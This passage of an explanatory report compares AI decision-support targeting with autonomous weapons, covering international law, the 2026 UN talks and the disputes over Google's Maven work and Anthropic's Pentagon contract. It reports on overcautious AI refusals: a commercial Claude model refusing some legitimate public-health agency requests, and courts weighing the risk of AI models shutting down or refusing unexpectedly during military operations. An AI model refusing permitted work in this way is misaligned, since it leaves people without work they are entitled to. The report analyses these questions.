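Even with full records, researchers would need enough strikes both with and without Maven to compare them. If civilians were harmed in one strike in five with Maven and one in seven without it, researchers would need nearly 700 strikes of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. There were only 217 strikes in Somalia over the four years. There were more than enough in Iran, but if Maven supported almost all of them, there would be hardly any without it for comparison.

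It would be more practical to compare strikes within the Iran campaign, for instance those that reviewers examined for an hour with those they approved in a minute. Commanders probably give difficult targets more time, so researchers would have to compare targets of similar difficulty. They could also compare fixed sites whose records intelligence staff had recently updated with sites whose records were years old. If Minab was typical, the age of the record might matter more than whether a person or a detector first put the site on the list.

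## How do international law and diplomacy treat the two?

The law of war applies to every attack, whether a commander approves a target that software suggested or launches a drone that finds its own target. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years, but they have no forum dedicated to decision-support systems. In September 2026, a UN expert group agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. Two months later, the countries it reports to failed to agree to negotiate a treaty. Decision support falls under the general law of war, a few non-binding statements on military AI and, in some lawyers' view, the duty to review new weapons.

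### Judging an attack before launch or before approval

The duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions fall on the people who plan, approve and carry out an attack, and on the state they serve. Blanchard and Bruun report broad agreement that people may use automated tools to help meet these duties. But governments also widely accept that people must be able to reasonably foresee and control what a weapon does.

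The user of an autonomous weapon has to make the legal assessment before activating it, and that assessment has to stay valid until the weapon strikes or stops. Suppose an officer sends a drone to hunt for military trucks along an empty road for 20 minutes, and halfway through the flight a roadside market closes and shoppers leave along the road. If earlier video showed when the market closes, the officer may have broken the rule on precautions by launching. If instead a family's van breaks down there unexpectedly, the officer may have done everything the law requires, even if the drone kills the family. The assessment is more likely to go out of date on longer flights and in busier areas.

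Users of a decision-support system have to decide how far to trust what they see on the screen. They do not have to foresee what a drone will do in flight, because the system does not attack anything. A drone operator could therefore unlawfully kill a farmer by failing to anticipate his presence, while a commander using a decision-support system could do so by believing a label without good enough reason.

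### How far may a commander rely on a label?

Additional Protocol I has no rule about software, but it requires an attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. A similar presumption protects objects that normally have a civilian use, such as houses and schools. The treaty doesn't express doubt as a percentage, so a confidence score of 0.8 cannot determine whether these presumptions apply. An engineer may have chosen the software's threshold for showing a label simply to keep the number of boxes on the screen manageable.

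The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target gives more guidance, because what is feasible depends on the time and equipment available. An air-defence crew with a few seconds may have to act on the software's classification, but a commander planning tomorrow's attack on a depot should have someone check the original images.

The detector's past accuracy matters too. In the earlier invented example, only 15% of the flags were right in a district with few military vehicles, so nobody who knew that could reasonably attack based on a flag alone. Near the front line, 96% were right, so relying on a flag is more reasonable there, but a commander must still make a check that would take one minute.

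Software can help even less with proportionality, which requires a commander to weigh civilian lives against military advantage. Blanchard and Bruun ask whether relying on probabilities could erode the case-by-case care that the law expects. They say the long debate on autonomous weapons has paid little attention to this question. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and other experts have warned that decision-support software may undermine users' ability to make these judgments.

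Other laws apply if the software leads to an action besides an attack. If soldiers detain a driver because the software marked him as a fighter, the Geneva Conventions' rules on prisoners and civilians apply. Human rights law may limit how much data an army can collect to produce a list of suspected fighters. Blanchard and Bruun note that the talks on autonomous weapons have hardly explored these areas of law.

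### When does software need a legal review?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The protocol doesn't define these terms. Broadly, "means" are the weapons and equipment a force attacks with, and "methods" are the ways it uses them. An autonomous drone clearly needs a review. Blanchard and Bruun find it less clear whether decision-support systems do, especially when it comes to a single component, such as a critical piece of software.

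According to Blanchard and Bruun, the ICRC takes a broad view, arguing that a decision-support system is a means of warfare if it is part of a weapon platform, and a method of warfare if it influences how forces use weapons. A detector built into a missile launcher would therefore need a legal review, and so would software that ranks trucks for attack. Software that only counts aircraft for an intelligence report probably would not.

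The opposing view is that reviews should cover weapons and the parts they need to work, and that everything else is only information. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari gives the example of a military weather station that may send data to a missile battery, though the battery can fire without it. Forecasts, maps and radios all influence how forces use weapons, so a rule based on influence alone would be hard to limit. Opponents of review can also argue that a target list is neither lawful nor unlawful in itself, because that depends on what a commander does with it.

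States could answer the first objection by reviewing only software that nominates or ranks targets, since it affects an attack far more directly than a weather forecast does. The second objection would also exempt new rifles from review, because whether a soldier uses a rifle lawfully depends on the target, but new rifles still need a review.

Reviewers can also find that a system is lawful only in some circumstances. They might allow analysts to nominate targets based on the hypothetical detector's flags near the front line, but require a second source of information in the district where most flags are wrong. The ICRC's position is therefore the more convincing one for software that proposes targets. It is less convincing for software that only sorts images, although an update can make that software propose targets too.

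Even the broad reading would not cover some of the most important users. The United States and Israel have not joined Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 does not bind the forces that use Maven and Lavender. The United States reviews its weapons under its own rules, including Directive 3000.09. According to a UN transcript, Türkiye, which has not joined either, told the UN expert group in September 2026 that each state should conduct reviews under its own obligations. It also refused to accept that the group's text on reviews reflects law that binds every country. States that must carry out reviews do so themselves and don't have to publish the results.

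### Why the UN group discusses only autonomous weapons

The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a framework treaty with 128 member countries. Members have added five protocols, each on a kind of weapon, such as landmines or blinding lasers. This makes it a more natural place to discuss armed drones than software that gives advice.

The group's mandate has the same limit. In 2023 the members asked it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", concerning emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems (UN, 2025). The result could therefore become a treaty or remain a voluntary framework.

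Much of this is due to the history of the talks, which Blanchard and Bruun trace to the use of drones for targeted killing and to fears that new technology would allow killing without human oversight. The 2013 UN report that did most to start the talks focused on robotics and seldom mentioned AI. Since then, the group has mostly avoided treating AI as an essential part of an autonomous weapon. Its subject can therefore include a weapon with simple mechanical or electronic triggers, but not the most advanced AI for drawing up target lists.

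Concern about decision support came several years after the expert group was formed, with the wider debate about AI in society and reports of its use in Gaza and Ukraine. Diplomats had started with the weapon that worried them at the time, and had not compared the two technologies and concluded that decision support was safer.

### The definition of September 2026

The group had three years to finish its work, the longest mandate it had received, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. It adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to EJIL: Talk!, the report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as at least one weapon and other technology "operating together" that are capable of finding, choosing and attacking a target without their operator intervening. The attack must be one that "results in loss of life".

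This wording would cover the drone that searches a road for trucks. It would not cover the surveillance drone whose label goes to an analyst, a commander and a weapon crew, because people intervene before the attack. But three parts of it make the boundary less clear.

The first is "operating together". An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), used "functionally integrated combination". Sari argues that those words limited the definition to components with a meaningful link to the weapon, which would have left out the weather station. The group's Dutch chair said that the new words convey the same meaning and avoid terms that delegations might understand differently. Sari doubts this, because armies increasingly connect many sensors, computers and weapons in one network. A detector might send a truck's position to an analyst in the morning and straight to an autonomous drone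 in the afternoon. It would then be operating together with a weapon, though nobody built it for that purpose.

The definition also depends on what a system is "capable of" doing. The chair told delegates that neither a system's purpose nor its main function matters, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on them. On this reading, a Patriot battery would probably count as an autonomous weapon even in manual mode, since its crew could switch it to auto-fire. Sari warns that, read literally, the definition might also cover sensors and analysis software because they could contribute to an autonomous attack. States might then have to review them under Article 36. He is unsure whether the group intended this.

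The phrase "results in loss of life" causes a different problem. Lundgren and Wood think it makes the definition far too broad, because a system designed to shoot down missiles can kill people if debris falls on a town.

The group settled one question much as the American directive does. A weapon counts as autonomous if it is sent against a whole category of targets, but not if people have chosen the specific group it is sent against. The chair recorded this understanding shortly before the report's adoption, though he called the whole definition a working one.

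Before the final session, the ICRC (2026) called the draft definition "workable and principled" and urged states not to narrow it. It also proposed adding a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly and a rule that states use the rest only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A farmer's truck becomes a military objective only through its use, for instance if soldiers fill it with shells, which a camera may not detect.

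Under the ICRC's proposal, an autonomous drone could attack the tank but not the truck. A commander using decision support could still approve an attack on the truck after weighing evidence about what it was carrying. This is one of the clearest legal reasons to treat the two differently, because it depends on what a sensor can observe. It assumes that the commander actually looks at the evidence.

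### The review conference of November 2026

Support for a treaty grew while the group was working. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. A year later there were over 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch complained that the group's report did not reflect all its progress, but still considered the report a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

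The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a legally binding protocol. By midweek, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal shrank. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but his account is detailed and agrees with news reports on the outcome. Russia held up the agenda on the Monday. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all the important words in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday they considered a "framework protocol", though hardly anyone seemed to know what that was.

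At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text on the screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

The group will therefore "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only after that whether it should be binding. According to JURIST, the conference's Swiss president defended this as a "significant step forward". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Beatrice Fihn, founder of Lex International, who called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

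The outcome changes little for image sorting. The new mandate is still about lethal autonomous weapons, so whatever the group produces will apply to decision-support software only in borderline cases under the definition of those weapons. A binding protocol would have widened the legal gap between the two by adding specific rules for autonomous weapons while leaving decision support under the general law of war.

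### What governments say about the human role

The United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty. Russia argued that existing law governs autonomous technologies, and that the group should balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Most participating governments disagreed, arguing that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions.

Governments also use different terms for the human role. The American standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment". Britain has used "context-appropriate human involvement". In a 2019 paper for the expert group, Australia described a "system of control", in which people limit a weapon at many stages, from design and training to the orders for a particular attack. The ICRC and many of the states that want a treaty prefer "meaningful human control".

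"Control" suggests that a person can affect what the weapon does, while "judgment" and "involvement" can take place entirely before launch. An officer who studies a road and then releases a drone with no radio link has used judgment but has little control over what happens next. Under the Australian approach, the limits the officer set before launch would count as part of the control.

In March 2026, the group discussed a draft that used the phrase "context appropriate human judgment and control" to try to combine the two ideas. Türkiye still wanted the record to state that such terms create no new legal standards and do not require constant, direct control of a weapon.

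Britain defines autonomy relatively narrowly, which makes it easier to keep promises like the one in its 2022 doctrine. The doctrine, which Lundgren and Wood quote, still states that the country "does not possess armed autonomous aircraft systems" and has no intention of developing them.

These phrases all come from debates about weapons, and none specifies how long a commander should spend on a computer's list of targets. Positions on decision support are less developed. Blanchard and Bruun report that a number of policymakers and campaign groups want an international response to it. Some campaigners have begun to describe it together with autonomous weapons. After the November conference, for example, the head of Stop Killer Robots spoke of autonomous weapons technology "including AI in the targeting cycle". Russia, by contrast, argues that existing law is enough, and that argument would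 apply at least as strongly to software that leaves the decision to a person.

### Wider talks on military AI

Decision support does come up in three broader discussions.

| Forum or document | Does it cover decision support? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| UN expert group on autonomous weapons | No, except perhaps as part of a weapon system | Undecided until 2028 |
| General Assembly resolution 79/239 (2024) | Yes, as a form of military AI | Not binding |
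| Summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) | Yes, as a form of military AI | Not binding |
| US-led political declaration (2023) | Yes, as a form of military AI | Not binding |

On 24 December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239. It asked the secretary-general to collect views on military AI, focusing on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons, which already had their own talks. The request gave critics of decision support an official way to submit their objections. Blanchard and Bruun cite submissions from April 2025 by the ICRC, by campaigners in New Zealand, and by Ingvild Bode and colleagues, whose paper was specifically about decision support.

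The Netherlands hosted the first REAIM summit in 2023, and South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in 2024. The Seoul summit produced a "Blueprint for action". Like the resolution, the blueprint affirms that military AI must comply with international law and that responsibility stays with people.

The United States published its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in November 2023 and invited other countries to endorse it. The declaration calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias, which is the problem that matters most for image sorting.

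All three documents tell states to keep people responsible and to train them, but none sets a minimum time for a review or requires anyone to measure how many wrong nominations reviewers catch. An army could follow all three and still approve each target in 20 seconds. However, because the documents are so general, more countries can accept them, including some that would refuse a treaty.

### Three options for decision support

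Blanchard and Bruun set out three ways states could deal with decision support. They could add it to the talks on autonomous weapons, open a separate process, or make no special rules and rely on broader principles for military AI.

Adding AI image sorting to the existing talks would save money and use what diplomats have learned in ten years about how people work with automated weapons. It would also suit systems that serve both purposes, such as a detector that sends its results sometimes to an analyst and sometimes to a drone. But because the expert group takes a technology-neutral approach, it could neglect problems specific to AI, such as poor training data. It might also miss lessons from healthcare and policing, where regulators are dealing with AI that advises people on serious decisions. And the subject may be too large for the group.

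The events of November 2026, after Blanchard and Bruun wrote, make this option less attractive. A group that needs everyone's agreement and could not keep the word "negotiate" is unlikely to agree quickly on software that many armies already use daily. Governments that oppose a treaty on autonomous weapons could also use the broader subject to slow the talks.

A separate process could take place in the General Assembly, at the REAIM summits or in a new working group under the convention. It could cover human rights and data collection as well as attacks. Diplomats would need new research, and they would first have to agree on what software to discuss, which could take years. They could also end up with two sets of rules for the same equipment. A Patriot battery might fall under one set in manual mode and another in auto-fire mode, with different requirements for its crew.

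Making no special rules, which is roughly the present situation, keeps states flexible and avoids arguments about definitions. But principles broad enough to cover both aircraft maintenance and target lists give little guidance on how to check a target.

Blanchard and Bruun think that the similarities and differences between the two technologies could justify any of these options, and that the choice depends on what governments are willing to do. They recommend that states at least consider a dedicated process. The most practical version would cover only software used to nominate or rank people and objects for attack. Leaving out repairs, supply and most image sorting would avoid much of the argument over scope.

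The UN General Assembly looks like the best place to address AI image sorting, because a majority there can adopt a resolution even if the United States or Russia objects. The resolution would not bind the armies that matter most, but it could ask governments to publish how many of the targets suggested by their software human reviewers rejected. American officials left that figure out of their statements on the war with Iran.

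## Where have technology companies drawn the line?

Google gave up its Project Maven contract in 2019, after employees argued that even sorting drone footage put the company in the business of war. It has since dropped its ban on weapons work. In 2026 Anthropic accepted the use of its AI model, Claude, for intelligence analysis and military planning, but refused its use for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon has since stopped using Claude.

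### Google's work for Project Maven

Drew Cukor, who ran Maven day to day, wanted Google more than any other supplier. He failed to win over its research laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain, so he turned to Google Cloud, which was looking for customers. As Katrina Manson told Hendrix, Google Cloud began work on algorithms to recognise objects in drone video, and on a map display that Cukor hoped would become a "Google Earth for war". The display would have gone further than labelling objects by also showing people where those objects were.

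When the contract became public in March 2018, Google said the software flagged images for people to review and was for "non-offensive uses only". Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, told employees that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons.

More than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." They accepted that Greene had ruled out a few direct uses, but argued that once Google delivered the technology, the military could easily use it to help with those tasks. They asked Google to cancel the project and promise never to build "warfare technology".

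Hundreds of academics supported them in an open letter from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers who campaign against autonomous weapons. The academics predicted that commanders who came to trust the software would be tempted to reduce human review, and that autonomous drones would then be a short step away. They also feared that Google's data on people's private lives might be used for targeting.

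Google's account of the software was accurate in 2018, when the software only labelled objects, but the critics were right about where the programme was heading. Manson told Hendrix that campaigners' fears were "well-founded", because Maven's team had been trying from the beginning to put AI on drones and perhaps on missiles.

Some of Maven's supporters think the protest led to deaths. Kraus quotes a team member who blamed Google's resistance for the 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians, saying the victims would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone feeds sooner. This claim is hard to assess because Google's algorithms kept working in Afghanistan until the contract ended, other suppliers followed, and nobody can know whether a better detector would have changed the crew's minds. A Google engineer who had opposed the contract complained that people always say AI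 will save lives but "don't really specify how".

### The 2018 promise and its removal

In June 2018 Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract. A few days later Pichai published AI principles under which Google would not build weapons or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". The principles also ruled out surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Pichai said the company would still work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

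This was much less than the employees had asked for, and it did not settle their main argument. The principal purpose of a detector is to find objects, so Google could have argued that Maven's first algorithms complied. Software that recommends trucks as targets would be harder to defend, since it could arguably "directly facilitate" injury.

In February 2025 Google removed the list of things it would not build from its AI principles. In the new version, Google promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but does not rule out weapons. The word "appropriate" is as flexible here as it is in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, the executives who announced the change, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national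 security.

Employees protested less this time. Manson told Hendrix that many companies now let employees who object to government work move to other parts of the business, which has satisfied some of them. In December 2025, Google's Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for everyday AI tools. By June 2026, the Pentagon was testing models from Google, OpenAI and xAI as replacements for Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Google's principles would no longer forbid its models from selecting targets, though none of this means that they do.

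### What Anthropic accepted and refused

Anthropic was already working closely with the military when its dispute began. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the company won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms allowed military users to analyse foreign intelligence, collect some intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

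That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of them but kept those two.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the company's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). ("Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) He wrote that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values, and that the law had not caught up with AI's ability to piece together scattered personal data. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was mainly practical. He wrote that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them and cannot be relied on to exercise the judgment of trained troops. He offered to help the Pentagon make such systems more reliable, and accepted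 that autonomous weapons might one day "prove critical for our national defense". More reliable AI could therefore remove most of his objection, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks a machine should not decide to kill.

Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as ones that choose and attack targets automatically and "take humans out of the loop entirely". This is narrower than the American directive's definition, which also covers drones that attack unless a supervisor stops them. Those drones fall outside Amodei's definition because a supervisor with a veto is not entirely out of the loop.

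The statement lists "intelligence analysis" and "operational planning" among Claude's military uses. It does not mention target lists, but ranking trucks for a commander could count as either of those uses.

### The Pentagon's answer

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. By the court's undisputed account, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would let the Pentagon exclude it on security grounds. He also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused, and pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic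 as a danger while also treating Claude as essential.

On the 27th President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, and in early March he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws.

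Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, set out the department's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and that it had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He also complained that the company's leaders had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

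Amodei (2026) replied in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the two limits concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". The court record mostly supports him. Before the designation, he had told the Pentagon that he had no objection to how it had used Claude in the disputed operation. But Michael's complaint about an approval role had some basis if his account of a December 2025 meeting is correct. He said Anthropic's leaders had suggested that the military could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits, but an air-defence crew with seconds to act could not wait for such a call.

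The Pentagon's conduct makes its fear of sabotage harder to believe. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts, two results

Anthropic sued in California and Washington because different courts review the two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising official policy, denied it a fair hearing, and produced no evidence that the company could or would sabotage its model. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Her ruling also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

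The federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one, under a 2018 law that defines supply chain risk more broadly. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition covers anyone who may manipulate a product so that it fails, even with good intentions. It "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion. The majority took seriously the possibility of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. It found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

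Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was about deliberate subversion and did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The exclusion remains in force unless that court or the Supreme Court intervenes. The Pentagon has already replaced Claude. Michael told Vincent in September that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago", and BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported in early October that the Pentagon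 had stopped using Anthropic's tools.

### Claude's part in the Iran campaign

Claude was still running inside the Maven Smart System when the bombing of Iran began on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. Manson told Hendrix that she had confirmed this through her own reporting, and Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* cites Washington Post sources who said the same. Michael said that the Maven work had since moved off Anthropic's models, which also confirms that Claude had been in use.

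Claude's role is less certain. The Post's sources said Maven was providing real-time targeting and ranking targets, but Maven also includes detectors and other software. CNN's sources went further, saying tools like Claude flagged potential targets for commanders. Central Command acknowledged using AI tools but did not name Maven or Claude.

If these reports are right, Claude was helping to choose targets for a bombing campaign while Anthropic was fighting the government over autonomous weapons. That would not have broken the company's terms as long as people approved each strike.

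### Other companies' terms

OpenAI announced a deal for the military's classified networks within hours of the measures against Anthropic. Scientific American reports that OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility, then added limits on surveillance after a backlash. The part of the contract that OpenAI published allows the Pentagon to use the company's models for all lawful purposes, but bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

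This clause forbids much less than it seems to, because Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgment but doesn't require a person to approve each strike. A drone that had passed the Pentagon's senior review might therefore not break the contract. If the Pentagon relaxed its policy, the contract's limit could relax too.

Anduril, a defence contractor, makes armed drones. In 2023, its chief executive said that an operator makes the final decision on each target when people use its Altius drones, but did not commit the company to refusing customers who wanted to use them differently.

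| Company | Fully autonomous weapons | Targeting support for a human decision-maker |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 principles | Prohibited | Unclear: depends on "directly facilitate injury" |
| Google, since February 2025 | Not ruled out; "appropriate human oversight" | Not ruled out |
| OpenAI, published contract terms | Prohibited where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | Allowed if lawful |
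| Anthropic, military terms in early 2026 | Prohibited | Not specifically prohibited |
| Anduril | Sells drones that can reportedly complete a mission alone | Compatible with its business |

### Two objections to the same technology

Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) describes the Anthropic dispute as a return of the tensions over Project Maven. But Anthropic's position in 2026 was closer to that of Google's managers in 2018 than to that of the protesting employees. The managers defended Maven because the software only flagged images and people reviewed them. Anthropic could accept Claude's work in Maven for much the same reason. The employees rejected that reasoning because they thought anyone who helps an army find targets shares responsibility for what the army does to them.

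The rule the employees wanted would have kept Google from ever building the detector for the military. Anthropic's rule allows Claude to label the farmer's truck as probably military and rank it near the top of a commander's list, but not to send the drone. If the commander approves the whole list without checking it, the farmer is killed even though the Pentagon has kept to Anthropic's terms.

Amodei refuses autonomous weapons mainly because the models make too many mistakes, which is also a reason to worry about target lists. Anthropic can reply that a person is there to catch the mistakes. That is reasonable if the person has enough time and evidence, though the experiments with cadets and sonar operators suggest that people catch many errors but not all. Anthropic's terms, as the court describes them, set no standard for how carefully anyone must check.

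The employees' rule also has a drawback, because a company that refused all warfare technology would probably have to refuse software that maps hospitals so that pilots can avoid them. Anthropic's line allows such uses, but it relies on military users to ensure that a person actually makes the decision.

### What a supplier can see and stop

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's limits on military use were purely contractual. The company had no way to find out whether the military followed them. It could not see the military's prompts, and it could not change or shut down a model once the Pentagon or a contractor had installed it. Claude Gov recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic had no access to them.

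The appeals court in Washington stressed a different kind of control, which Anthropic has because it trains each new version of Claude and the Pentagon cannot keep using an old one forever. Both courts can be right, since the company could not interfere with an operation under way but could make its next model more likely to refuse certain requests. The Pentagon and cloud providers test each new version before approving it, which would give the military some protection.

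Trained refusals can be clumsy. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, until Anthropic helped to fix the problem. Refusals are also a poor way to enforce a limit on autonomous weapons, because a request to rank ten vehicles by military value can look the same whether a commander will read the answer or a program will send it straight to a drone. A detector like Google's receives video and returns boxes, so it never gets a request it could refuse.

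OpenAI said it would have more control because its models would run only in the cloud, with its own safety checks and cleared staff involved. Keeping a model off the drone makes some autonomous weapons harder to build, but a drone with a working link could still take instructions from the cloud. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's arrangement as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo and later apologised for the memo's tone.

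A supplier that wanted to know whether its limits worked could ask for records, such as the share of Claude's suggested targets that reviewers rejected, instead of live access. The Pentagon would still have to agree to share these records, and they would give the supplier no power over any particular strike.

### Who should set the limits?

The strongest argument against Anthropic is that voters did not choose its executives. In Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), the Pentagon says it will not let a supplier "insert itself into the chain of command". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Joel Thayer argues more carefully in the America First Policy Institute's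 *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but can't expect to become embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

Thayer is right that dependence matters. Michael admitted to Vincent that relying on a single model had been a mistake, and a supplier has more power when the Pentagon cannot quickly replace it. But a limit written into a contract is different from a veto over an operation, because the Pentagon knew about both restrictions when it signed and could have bought another model for the work they ruled out. The suggestion of a real-time phone call was much closer to a veto.

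Accountability to voters also supports legislation more than it supports a contract clause that allows "any lawful use". Congress has passed no general ban on autonomous weapons, so such a clause leaves most of the decision to the department that wants to use them. NOTUS reported in June that senators from both parties had been pushing for firmer limits. If Congress adopted those limits, they would bind the Pentagon no matter which company supplied the software.

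One company's refusal doesn't stop others from doing the work. Microsoft and Amazon were happy to take Google's place, according to Kraus, and by September 2026 Maven's users had moved to models from OpenAI and xAI. Michael said the users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok "way faster" than both.
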